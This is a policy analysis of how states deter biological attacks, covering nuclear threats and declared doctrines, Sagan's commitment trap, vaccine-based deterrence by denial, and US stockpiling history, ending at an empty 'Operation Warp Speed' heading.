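The best-known nuclear threat against biological weapons was implicit. On 9 January 1991, shortly before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, US Secretary of State James Baker met Iraqi Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz and brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. Without mentioning nuclear weapons, Bush warned Saddam against using chemical or biological weapons, supporting terrorism against the coalition or destroying Kuwait's oil fields. If he did any of these, the American people would "demand the strongest possible response", and he and his country would "pay a terrible price".

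Baker later wrote that he had deliberately given Aziz the impression that using chemical or biological weapons could bring nuclear retaliation. He called this policy calculated ambiguity, meaning that the United States left open whether it would answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. Bush had already privately ruled out nuclear retaliation at a meeting in December 1990, according to the memoirs he wrote with Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser.

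Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons in the war, and several Iraqi officials later said they had feared a nuclear response. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, gives reasons to doubt them. By the time they spoke, Iraq could gain sympathy by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats. Iraqi leaders may also have preferred to tell their generals they had saved the country from a nuclear attack than to admit they had feared for their own lives. Saddam also did two of the three things Bush had warned him against: he ordered terrorist attacks, and Iraqi troops set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields.

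Baker had told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi government as well as liberate Kuwait. He made this threat openly and tied it specifically to those weapons, so it could explain why Saddam burned the oil fields but did not use chemical or biological weapons, whether or not he believed the nuclear hint.

### What the nuclear powers have declared

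In 1995 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT unless they attacked it or its allies together with a nuclear state. In 1996 it signed a protocol to a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but said the protocol would "not limit options" if a treaty member attacked it with weapons of mass destruction. The 1995 promise formally remained in place, but this statement left open an exception for biological attack. To justify the exception, American officials relied on the legal doctrine of belligerent reprisal, which allows a state to break a rule in response to another state's violation if the response is proportionate and necessary to stop the violation.

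The Obama administration narrowed that exception in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear state that belonged to the NPT and was meeting its nuclear obligations. If such a state used chemical or biological weapons, it would face "a devastating conventional military response". But because biotechnology was developing so fast, the administration reserved the right to "make any adjustment in the assurance" that the biological threat might require. It made no such reservation for chemical weapons.

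In 2018 the first Trump administration put more emphasis on non-nuclear threats. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians, infrastructure or nuclear forces. A biological attack that killed many civilians would qualify.

In 2022 the Biden administration said that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but that they were also needed to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". It considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first but decided this was too risky, given the non-nuclear weapons its competitors were developing. The wording is less threatening than in 2018, but a severe biological attack could fall under either version.

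The second Trump administration has been preparing a successor, which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) described in early August as still forthcoming. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, is overseeing the work and has long argued that the United States should prepare for limited nuclear war. DeCamp's *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options* (2026) relays an NBC News report that the strategy will probably emphasise tactical nuclear weapons to give the president more options. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that defence officials were previewing this publicly by September. More small nuclear weapons could make a nuclear response to a biological attack look more proportionate, and therefore more credible and easier to order.

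The other nuclear powers have made very different commitments.

| Country | Statement | Operative words | Meaning for a biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear deterrence policy, November 2024 | Reserves a nuclear response to "nuclear and/or other types of weapons of mass destruction" | Covers attacks on Russia, its allies and its forces abroad |
| Britain | Integrated Review, 2021 | Promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT members, but may "review this assurance" | Could withdraw the promise if biological or similar threats made this necessary |
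| France | Speech by President Jacques Chirac, 2006 | A response that "could also be of a different kind" from a conventional one | Hints at nuclear retaliation against states using weapons of mass destruction |
| India | Cabinet statement, January 2003 | "will retain the option of retaliating with nuclear weapons" | Applies to a "major attack" on India or on Indian forces anywhere |
| China | Defence white paper, 2019 | No first use "at any time and under any circumstances" | Rules out a nuclear response |

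Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their NPT obligations, but it reserves the right to review that promise if a chemical or biological threat makes it necessary. It would therefore have to change its policy before a nuclear response against such a state was consistent with it. In the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024), the policy analyst Eva Siegmann slightly overstates this position when she says that Britain explicitly reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in these circumstances. Britain has never extended the promise to Russia or China.

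France attaches a different condition to its promise not to use nuclear weapons. In 2015 President François Hollande limited the promise to non-nuclear states that respected their international obligations on all weapons of mass destruction. A state that broke the BWC could therefore lose this protection even if it had no nuclear programme.

India's statement on biological weapons is an exception to its general policy of no first use. The statement does not specify how many deaths would make an attack "major". A terrorist attack would also raise the question of whether India could hold Pakistan responsible.

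Russia's policy is worrying because Russian officials already claim that the United States supports military biological work in laboratories on Russia's borders. If they blamed a natural outbreak among Russian troops on one of these laboratories, they could say that it met the conditions for nuclear use. They have not made that argument, and the policy permits a nuclear response without requiring one.

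### Threatening a state that can strike back

In 1991 the United States was threatening Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons and faced more than half a million coalition troops. Iraq could not have answered an American nuclear strike in kind, whereas Russia or China could destroy American cities. That danger makes a nuclear threat hard to believe after an attack with few American casualties, as Mauroni and Cross argue about Taiwan. L would still be enormous, but q, the chance of retaliation, would be much lower.

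The United States would also find it much harder to threaten a nuclear-armed state's leaders with removal from power, the threat that may really have deterred Saddam. Leaders who expected an invasion to overthrow them would have little reason to hold back their own nuclear weapons.

American, British and French promises not to use nuclear weapons cover the countries against which a nuclear threat would be easiest to believe, because those countries could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The promises leave the three governments free to threaten nuclear-armed states, which would be the least likely to believe them. A threat against a nuclear-armed state would be most credible after an attack that had killed vast numbers of people.

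### Sagan's commitment trap

Sagan accepts that nuclear threats can deter biological attacks, but he objects to them because of what might happen when they fail. If a president has hinted at nuclear retaliation and an enemy attacks anyway, the president may feel obliged to use nuclear weapons to protect the country's reputation for keeping its word. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

Sagan lists five things that affect whether an enemy believes a threat: the interests at stake, the harm the enemy's reply would do, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from not following through. An enemy can estimate most of these before a crisis and knows that leaders exaggerate. According to Sagan, a new threat significantly changes only the last. The threat deters more because it makes the leader less free to back down, which also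 makes it more dangerous.

Sagan has no nuclear example, but he finds the same pressure in the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned vaguely that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had, he told his advisers he should have said the United States did not care. Because he had said otherwise, he believed doing nothing would increase the risks. The example supports Sagan's account of how leaders think, although Kennedy would have faced strong pressure to act even without the warning.

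Ambiguity is supposed to leave a president room to choose. Sagan thinks ambiguity is hard to maintain because other officials keep making the threat more definite. In 1996 a Pentagon official named a particular nuclear bomb as the weapon of choice against a suspected chemical plant in Libya, and the Pentagon then had to deny that it was considering a nuclear attack. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American nuclear forces, incorrectly told reporters that under American policy nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. A foreign government could hardly be sure that he had misstated the policy.

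An invented example shows Sagan's worry. Suppose that without a nuclear threat, there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious biological attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the victim would answer it with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is 0.5 per cent. Now suppose a threat cuts the chance of an attack to 6 per cent but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation to 30 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use rises to 1.8 per cent, more than three times as high. To avoid raising the chance of nuclear use, the threat would have to cut the chance of an attack to below 1.7 per cent.

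A supporter of the threat could accept these figures and still want to keep it, because in every hundred such crises it prevents four biological attacks and adds a little over one nuclear response. Sagan described the choice in much the same way in *Correspondence*, a later exchange with critics, where he asked whether better deterrence of chemical and biological attacks is worth a greater likelihood of nuclear retaliation when deterrence fails.

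Nuclear threats might also cause unintended attacks. A leader who fears that a nuclear strike will kill him may give his commanders advance permission to retaliate. In April 1990 Saddam told visiting US senators that he had ordered commanders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if a nuclear weapon hit an Iraqi city and they heard nothing from their superiors. This complicates Koblentz's account of Iraq's secret deterrent, because Saddam had disclosed the standing orders, though not the biological warheads. In January 1991 American bombs set off such a large explosion at an ammunition store near Basra that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. An Iraqi missile commander with standing orders and no contact with his superiors might have suspected the same.

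### An experiment on the trap

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, tested one part of Sagan's argument, the idea that a president would suffer politically at home for backing down. They gave about 1,000 Americans a story in which a fictional president learned that North Korea was about to use chemical weapons. Depending on the version they read, the president only announced the intelligence, warned of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, or explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons.

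North Korea attacked Okinawa anyway, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Half the stories ended with a nuclear response and half with a conventional one. The participants said how much they approved of the president's handling of the crisis and whether they would prefer to use nuclear weapons.

When the president responded with conventional weapons, participants who had read the ambiguous threat approved of him about as much as those who had read no threat. Those who had read an explicit promise of a nuclear response approved significantly less. After an ambiguous threat, participants approved of the president less if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't. Neither kind of threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike.

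To check whether the participants had missed the nuclear hint in the ambiguous threat, the researchers asked 151 people what they expected the president to do. Respondents thought nuclear use was only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the ambiguous one, and the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have understood the hint without treating it as a promise.

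The results support an objection that Susan Martin, the political scientist who defended biological deterrence, had made in her exchange with Sagan. She argued that leaders lose credibility for failing to punish an attack, but not for choosing a different means of punishment. A president who had threatened terrible retaliation could therefore carry out the threat with conventional bombing.

However, the experiment tested ordinary Americans, while Sagan also worried about what allies and enemies would think. A president might also wrongly believe that the public would punish restraint, and act on that belief. The weapon in the experiment was chemical, and participants knew who had used it, whereas the source of many biological attacks would be in doubt. That doubt would give a president another excuse not to use nuclear weapons, so the trap is probably weaker in a biological case.

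The finding also weakens the case for ambiguous threats. If a president can back down from a threat without political damage, an enemy has less reason to believe it. Smetana and his colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes ambiguous threats less effective than explicit ones. In the invented example, the chance of nuclear retaliation might stay near 5 per cent, but the chance of an attack might also stay near 10 per cent.

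### Whether to keep the nuclear threat

Siegmann opposes using nuclear threats to deter biological attacks. She argues that biological attacks are harder to attribute than nuclear ones, so an attacker may not expect retaliation, and that extending nuclear deterrence to biological weapons could further erode the taboo on nuclear use. Western governments have condemned Russia for making nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, and she thinks they should not make such threats themselves. She prefers early detection of disease and good preparation, which would leave an attacker with less to gain.

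Her point about attribution is convincing for a secret attack, but less so for one in an open war. She also calls the record of nuclear deterrence questionable because governments keep accusing one another of having biological weapons. But a nuclear threat is meant mainly to stop countries from using these weapons, so secret programmes may continue even if the threat succeeds.

It is hard to measure whether threats erode the taboo. Smetana and his colleagues found that reading a nuclear threat did not make Americans more willing to use nuclear weapons, which counts slightly against Siegmann's concern. But reading one story in a survey is very different from hearing official statements for decades. Threats can also influence other governments. During the 1991 war, the Indian politician Rajiv Gandhi said for the first time that he would support Indian nuclear tests and deployment if the United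 States used nuclear weapons. Twelve years later India, by then a nuclear power, adopted its own policy of threatening nuclear retaliation for a biological attack.

People who want to keep the threat of nuclear retaliation reply that the United States has given up its own chemical and biological weapons and cannot retaliate in kind. They think conventional bombing might not frighten a government that already expects a conventional war. They also doubt that American policy makes other countries want nuclear weapons. Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official in the 1990s, said that countries seeking nuclear weapons were responding to their neighbours or trying to dominate their regions. David Gompert, an American defence analyst, went further, arguing that using nuclear weapons after a biological attack would make further use of weapons of mass destruction less likely.

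Sagan points out that both sides make inconsistent claims. Supporters of American nuclear threats claim that the threats strongly influence enemies considering a biological attack but have no influence on countries considering a nuclear programme. Opponents claim that nobody would believe a nuclear threat against a biological attack, but also that the existence of nuclear weapons would deter one without any threat. Gompert's argument has a similar gap, because countries that saw the United States use nuclear weapons might build their own.

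The opponents are probably right that nuclear weapons deter the worst attacks without an explicit threat. No government could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans and feel safe from a nuclear response just because a policy document had promised a conventional one. Sagan makes the same point about his own proposal. An official threat therefore matters most for smaller attacks, for which a nuclear response would be hardest to justify.

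### Conventional and economic responses

Sagan would replace ambiguity about nuclear retaliation with a public promise that conventional retaliation will be "certain, swift, and devastating". A president could keep that promise without ending the practice of not using nuclear weapons, and officials would find it easier to repeat accurately. Sagan admits that it would deter some attackers less than ambiguity would. It would also work better against a country like Iraq than against Russia or China, which could respond to heavy conventional bombing by escalating.

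The United States can also punish an attacker economically. A 1991 law requires it to impose sanctions once it determines that a foreign government has used chemical or biological weapons. It applied this law to Russia in August 2018, five months after the nerve agent attack in Britain. The sanctions stopped some exports and loans but did not prevent Russia from using a nerve agent against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny two years later. Sanctions are a weak deterrent to an attacker that expects to win a war, but a government can impose them on less certain evidence because it can lift them if it turns out to be wrong.

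## How vaccines and public health could deter an attack

Siegmann and others who distrust nuclear threats would rather deter a biological attack by convincing an enemy that it would fail, a strategy called deterrence by denial. A vaccine protects people no matter who released the pathogen, so this strategy does not depend on identifying the attacker. According to the National Defense University's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2*, adversaries are less likely to use biological weapons if they see credible evidence that the victim would quickly limit or reverse the effects.

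### The chain from detection to deterrence

For a defence to deter, somebody has to notice the outbreak early and laboratories have to identify the disease. The government then needs vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that work against it, and has to get them to people in time. Hospitals, ports and the armed forces have to keep working meanwhile. The enemy also has to know all this beforehand and conclude that it would gain little from an attack. If each of the first five steps had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, all five would work only 59 per cent of the time.

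Early detection is a weak point in the United States. Its BioWatch programme samples the air in more than 30 cities, but staff must take the filters to a laboratory, and false alarms have persisted for two decades. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes these problems in a chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues). Mauroni (2026) says in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* that companies offered better detectors, but Congress would not pay to improve the system and nobody wanted to be blamed for closing it. Even good detectors would mainly help doctors treat people who had already inhaled the agent.

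Countries with access to the same science can differ in how well they diagnose a disease. South Korea developed a COVID-19 test in two weeks, while faulty test kits delayed testing in the United States for most of February 2020.

Countermeasures exist for only some diseases. In 2021 the United States had approved vaccines for two of the ten agents that most concerned its military planners. It could try to develop others after an attack, but the first COVID-19 vaccines, which set a speed record, still took about 11 months to test and approve.

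Keeping a country running is also harder than keeping most people alive. In March 2020, COVID-19 spread through the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*. More than 1,000 of its roughly 4,800 crew caught the virus and one died, but the ship spent nearly two months in Guam. A biological attack with the same effect would have succeeded if its aim was to keep the carrier out of action.

Whether defences deter an attack depends on the enemy's judgement. A government can display its defences without breaking any treaty, which is an advantage over deterring with a biological arsenal. But publishing a list of vaccines also shows which diseases the government has no vaccine for. Good masks, clean indoor air and spare hospital beds do not have this drawback, because they help against many diseases.

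### How many people have to be vaccinated

Suppose each person with a contagious disease infects three others, and a vaccine prevents 80 per cent of infections among those who take it. If nobody is immune to begin with and people mix evenly, vaccinating a share v of the population reduces the number each case infects to 3 × (1 − 0.8v). With half the population vaccinated, that number is 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. To bring it down to one, 0.8v has to equal two-thirds, which means about 83 per cent of people have to be vaccinated.

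| Share vaccinated | People each case infects | New cases in the fifth round of infection, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 24,300 |
| 50% | 1.8 | about 1,900 |
| 70% | 1.3 | about 400 |
| 83% | 1.0 | about 100 |
| 90% | 0.8 | about 40 |

If the government has a dose for everybody but only 60 per cent of people accept it, each case infects an average of 1.56 others, and buying more doses does not lower that number. Even a perfect vaccine would only reduce it to 1.2. If fewer than two-thirds of people accept vaccination, no vaccine can stop this disease from spreading without other measures. The government would gain more from clinics, nurses and people trusted by those who have doubts about vaccination.

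Other measures can reduce the share of people who need to be vaccinated. If isolating the sick cut the average number of people each patient infects from three to two, vaccinating 62.5 per cent of the population would be enough. But isolation also needs public cooperation. Even when national coverage looks high enough, the disease can keep spreading among people who refuse vaccines, because they often live near one another.

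Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes public acceptance one of five conditions for a credible defence, along with rapid detection, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, an adaptable drug industry, and good coordination between levels of government. She thinks COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked all five. Official advice kept changing, some state governments openly disregarded it, and Russian disinformation worsened public distrust. A defence ministry can build missile defences largely by itself, but a defence against disease can fail because millions of people decline an injection. An enemy can learn about this reluctance from published polls.

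The formula also assumes that people are vaccinated before the disease arrives. At three infections per case, one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round. If each round takes a week, the tenth comes in less than three months, long before a vaccine developed from scratch would be ready. Even a known vaccine takes time to make. When bird flu was spreading among American dairy cows, officials said manufacturers could produce 125 million doses within 130 days. At two doses per person, that would cover fewer than one in five Americans. A vaccine that arrives after four months could save many lives in a long epidemic, but it would not discourage an attacker who needed only two weeks of disorder to seize an island.

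### Diseases that do not spread between people

This arithmetic does not apply to anthrax, because people who catch it do not infect others. Vaccination protects only the person vaccinated, so there is no threshold to reach. If half the people exposed in an attack had taken an 80 per cent effective vaccine, it would prevent about 40 per cent of the expected illnesses, and each further vaccination would add the same benefit.

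Vaccinating a whole country against such a disease is therefore poor value, because almost everyone vaccinated would never be exposed. Vaccinating soldiers makes more sense, because an enemy has a particular reason to target them. For everyone else, the priority is getting antibiotics to people who were exposed before they fall seriously ill. Public acceptance still matters, but frightened people who know they were exposed are probably easier to persuade than healthy people asked to protect strangers.

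A state planning a limited war has more reason to choose a non-contagious disease than a contagious one, although contagious diseases get most of the public attention. A country could reach 83 per cent vaccination coverage against contagious diseases and still be badly prepared for an attack with a non-contagious one.

### Proposals to make biological weapons futile

Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, argued that technology used during the pandemic had made this kind of deterrence practical. Both had worked on biological defence at the Pentagon, Weber as the assistant secretary in charge. They wanted the United States to combine constant genetic monitoring, rapid tests and vaccine "platforms", which are production methods that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease without starting again. One COVID-19 vaccine candidate had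 reached clinical trials in just over a month. For anthrax, they recommended widespread vaccination, along with protective equipment and antibiotics placed in advance.

They thought the Pentagon should say openly that the purpose was deterrence. Their model was Able Response, a series of exercises held by the United States and South Korea between 2011 and 2015, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would achieve much. They also wanted Washington to stop using nuclear threats to deter biological attacks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American officials and politicians, has campaigned for similar technology under the name Apollo Program. In its July 2026 update, the commission calls for more investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and countermeasures.

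Two weeks later, Al Mauroni, who has worked on American chemical and biological defence for 40 years, replied to Parthemore and Weber in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (Mauroni, 2021). He pointed out that the adversary decides whether deterrence works, and thought the United States had too many unprotected cities and faced too many possible agents to persuade an enemy that any attack would fail. He saw the emergency vaccine programme and Able Response as ways to reduce casualties, and thought threats of punishment had to remain the main deterrent.

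Mauroni sets too high a standard for deterrence. A defence can deter without defeating every possible attack if it makes the enemy's expected gain smaller than its expected losses, so an enemy might give up on an attack that still had some chance of working. What officials called a programme also matters little, because an enemy that saw Americans developing a vaccine in record time could judge their defences for itself. His doubts about coverage are harder to answer. Parthemore and Weber wrote that their strategy would be credible only if Americans and their leaders were united against biological threats, and five years later they are not united.

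### The Belfer Center's framework

In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published the most detailed recent version of the idea, *Deterrence by Resilience*. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the work. The study treats defence as six connected tasks: prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and resilience, defined as the ability to limit harm and recover quickly. Its stated aim is to reduce an adversary's confidence that an attack will "succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage".

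Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend rules for high-risk research and for companies that sell DNA, so that fewer people can obtain dangerous material. To detect outbreaks, they want a national monitoring system that tests wastewater and looks for both known and unfamiliar organisms. Congress would set deadlines for detection and create a trust fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. They also want a permanent national service to trace the source of outbreaks.

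The study proposes a reserve of laboratories and factories that biotechnology companies would agree in advance to make available in a crisis. The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines agree to lend the Pentagon aircraft. Large hospitals would keep staff and contracts in place for drug trials, so that doctors could test a treatment within days of an outbreak. The study also recommends emergency response teams, regular exercises, more drug manufacturing at home and talks with China about reducing biological risks.

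Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that deterrence by denial and by punishment are both "increasingly insufficient", and present resilience as a new framework. Most of that framework is still denial, and its attribution work supports punishment, but they add recovery. An enemy who accepted that most Americans would survive an attack might still hope to paralyse the country for months, and that hope would be weaker if the country could recover in weeks.

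Their plan seems to have a gap. Its main recommendations would produce earlier warnings, faster trials and more doses, but none is mainly about persuading people to accept a vaccine. In the example where 60 per cent agree to take it, the disease would still spread even if the plan delivered the vaccine sooner.

The summary of a 2026 biosecurity workshop held by CGSR, a centre at Livermore, recommends separate deterrence strategies for particular kinds of attack and particular adversaries, and says that governments will have to live with some insecurity. Separate strategies account for the difference between contagious and non-contagious diseases better than a single framework does. They also require knowing what each adversary wants, which, according to the summary, Americans understand poorly.

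### Why denial alone is risky

The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) finds that American policy is weighted towards denial and calls relying on denial alone risky. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), two of the university's researchers, attribute part of the risk to the time it takes to develop, produce, distribute and administer countermeasures, during which an attacker can do a lot of damage. They would add "disruption", presumably of an enemy's preparations, to the usual tools.

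Better defences make a modest threat of punishment more effective, but they cannot easily replace it. An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker's expected gain (pG) exceeds its expected loss (qL). If success is worth 100 to the attacker and good defences cut the chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected gain falls from 50 to 10. An attacker that expects no punishment still has a reason to attack, and it can try again after a failure. If it expects to lose 20 through retaliation, the attack is worthwhile without the defences but not with them.

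Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and thinks a policy of denial could encourage biological weapons. If a government claims to be ready when its defences are weak, an enemy that sees through the claim learns that the government is worried and vulnerable. Other countries may also mistake defensive research for weapons work, especially when the Pentagon runs it in laboratories abroad. She still supports improving public health, but under civilian control and without presenting it as a deterrent.

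She favours "dissuasion" over denial. Dissuasion means convincing governments not to start a programme by publicising how hard these weapons are to make. Former American weapons scientists told researchers in her field that they had needed about 20 years to learn to work with their agents. Publicising such accounts could discourage a government that was merely curious, but it is less useful against Russia if, as the State Department believes, Russia already has a programme.

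### Whether natural and deliberate outbreaks need separate programmes

Since 2009, American strategies have covered natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and attacks together. Mauroni has objected to this for more than a decade. In *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (Mauroni, 2014), he warned that trying to get "two for one" would leave the country without a real programme against deliberate attack. Health officials sensibly concentrate on diseases that make many people ill every year, and neither anthrax nor smallpox was among their top 30.

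In *To fix America's biodefense strategy, think smaller*, Mauroni (2022) divides biodefense among public health agencies, police and emergency services, the armed forces, laboratory managers, and farmers. Each protects different people from different dangers. Vaccinating fit young soldiers before a war has little in common with protecting the elderly from influenza, and no vaccination campaign will stop a foreign government from building a weapon. Mauroni accepts that doctors would respond to all outbreaks in much the same way, but says that preventing outbreaks and protecting people beforehand are separate jobs.

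Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the main reply, although she shares some of his doubts about denial. She argues that the public health system will be the first to detect and handle any outbreak, whatever its cause, so improving it "will necessarily contribute" to defence against an attack. Nurses, laboratories, cold storage and public trust are useful in both natural and deliberate outbreaks, and a country cannot create them in the week after an attack.

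In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, a critique of a Washington think tank's biodefence plan, Mauroni repeats that response and recovery have much in common across natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. The two positions differ mainly on whether these common measures are enough, and they probably aren't. Unlike a natural epidemic, an enemy might choose targets to avoid the defences, strike several places at once and spread rumours about the cure. Some necessary supplies, such as anthrax vaccine, also have almost no use in ordinary medicine, so a health agency short of money would be tempted to drop them.

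The argument resumed in September 2026, when the US Army updated its biodefence strategy and one of the officers involved said that a pandemic must not stop the army from sending forces abroad. Mauroni (2026), in *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, complained that this confuses natural disease with weapons. The case of the *Theodore Roosevelt* weakens his objection, because a carrier stuck in port is equally useless whether its crew caught a natural virus or was attacked with a biological weapon.

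Mauroni is more persuasive when he disputes a claim by Asha George, a former director of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. She said that falling vaccination rates weaken Americans so much that a stronger nation could "push us around and take over". Mauroni supports vaccination, but in *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise* (Mauroni, 2026) he finds this scenario absurd. Childhood vaccines do not protect against the diseases that states have made into weapons, and measles would not allow another country to conquer the United States. Vaccine refusals still matter somewhat, because they give an enemy some idea of how many people would refuse a vaccine in an emergency.

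### How anyone could tell that an enemy was deterred

A year without a biological attack is weak evidence that defences deterred one. The enemy may have had no weapon, seen no use for one, feared retaliation or found the idea repugnant. In 2008 an American commission predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. They did not, but Mauroni refused to credit government policy, because terrorists might never have been interested in using such a weapon or capable of it.

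A defender could easily be wrong about whether its vaccines deterred an attack. In 1944, Allied intelligence thought Germany might put biological weapons in its V-1 missiles, and the Allies made more than a million doses of a vaccine against botulinum toxin before the Normandy landings. Germany had no such weapons, but without German records, the absence of an attack would look like a success for deterrence by denial.

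Iraq in 1991 is a better test because it did have biological weapons, though not very effective ones. The coalition's defences against them were poor. American forces lacked adequate detectors and enough anthrax and botulinum vaccine for everyone. Iraq still did not use its biological weapons, so if anything deterred Saddam, it was probably the American threats of punishment.

Some evidence suggests that weapons planners pay attention to defences. Ken Alibek wrote that Soviet officials became more interested in smallpox after the world eradicated it in 1980 and countries stopped vaccinating. If he is right, restoring vaccination might make smallpox less attractive as a weapon. But planners may then turn to another disease, and a defender watching only for smallpox would wrongly think it had deterred them.

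Convincing evidence that defences deter would have to come from the would-be attacker's side. It would show that leaders had a usable weapon and a reason to use it, knew about the victim's defences, and decided against an attack because of them. No published record shows this for any state. Parthemore and Weber describe what Able Response was supposed to make North Korea think, but cite no evidence of what its leaders did think. The lack of evidence hardly matters for most public health spending, since vaccines and laboratories also save lives in natural epidemics, but it matters a good deal for exercises staged mainly for an enemy to watch and for any decision to drop threats of punishment on the assumption that denial has replaced them.

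## Vaccine supply and distribution as a matter of national security

Armies protected their soldiers from disease long before governments talked about deterring a biological attack. George Washington had doctors inoculate his troops against smallpox in 1777. In testimony to the US Senate, Mendez (2024) lists Major Walter Reed's investigation around the time of the Spanish-American War among the American military's early contributions to medicine.

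Since the late 1990s, defence and security officials have also taken part in vaccinating civilians. They have helped decide which vaccines to buy, helped companies make them, stored them, organised deliveries and tried to use vaccines to influence other countries.

### Buying vaccines that have no other customers

Drug companies can sell influenza vaccine every winter, but governments are almost the only buyers of anthrax vaccine. President George W. Bush signed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004 to make the US government a dependable customer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years so that companies could start work knowing the money would still be there when they had a product to sell.

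Before health officials can spend this money to counter an agent, the Department of Homeland Security must determine that the agent is a "material threat" to the population, serious enough to affect national security. A disease does not qualify just because it kills thousands of Americans every year.

The first large purchase failed. In November 2004 the government ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million from VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. The government would pay little until delivery, so VaxGen had to finance years of work itself. It fell behind schedule, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month, Bush signed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). BARDA pays companies in stages while they develop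 a product.

BioShield has also helped in natural epidemics. The act let the Food and Drug Administration authorise unapproved products in an emergency, and the agency used that power for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

### Storing them

Congress first paid for a national stockpile of emergency medicines in the late 1990s, mainly because it feared terrorism. The stockpile became the Strategic National Stockpile in 2003, when the Department of Homeland Security took charge of it. The Department of Health and Human Services took it back the following year. Staff keep some supplies packed for delivery anywhere in the country within 12 hours.

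Spending on the US Strategic National Stockpile favoured defence against an attack. According to a 2021 investigation by *The New York Times*, anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, took up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about half a billion dollars for most of the previous decade. Officials had also given out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, nurses had to reuse masks. Countries around the world were trying to buy masks at once in spring 2020, which weakens the argument that masks need less stockpiling because they are easier than anthrax vaccine to buy in an emergency.

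Supplies bought in case of an attack have sometimes been useful in a natural outbreak. The United States spent more than $1 billion on a newer smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox. When mpox spread in 2022, American clinics gave more than a million doses. But officials had let about 20 million older doses expire while they waited for a version with a longer shelf life, and the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country when the outbreak began.

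### The smallpox plan of 2002

President George W. Bush's smallpox campaign of December 2002 aimed to vaccinate 440,000 health workers first, ideally within 30 days, but reached only about 9 per cent of them. The plan was then to vaccinate up to 10 million more health and emergency workers, followed by any member of the public who insisted, but those stages never really began.

The armed forces did far better because they could order soldiers to accept the vaccine. Nurses could refuse, and many had good reasons. The vaccine contained a live virus that could spread to patients with weak immune systems, and doctors expected it to kill one or two of every million people vaccinated. In March 2003, reports of heart inflammation and heart attacks after vaccination alarmed volunteers. Congress did not pass a compensation law until April, after most hospitals had decided whether to take part. By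 then American troops were in Iraq and had found no smallpox.

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reviewed the vaccination campaign in 2005. It found that officials had never properly explained why the threat justified vaccination, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) seemed unable to speak freely about it. Intelligence agencies usually keep such reasons secret, but people want to hear them before deciding whether to accept a small risk of death. Treating the campaign as a security matter probably made it harder to persuade people to be vaccinated.

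### Operation Warp Speed

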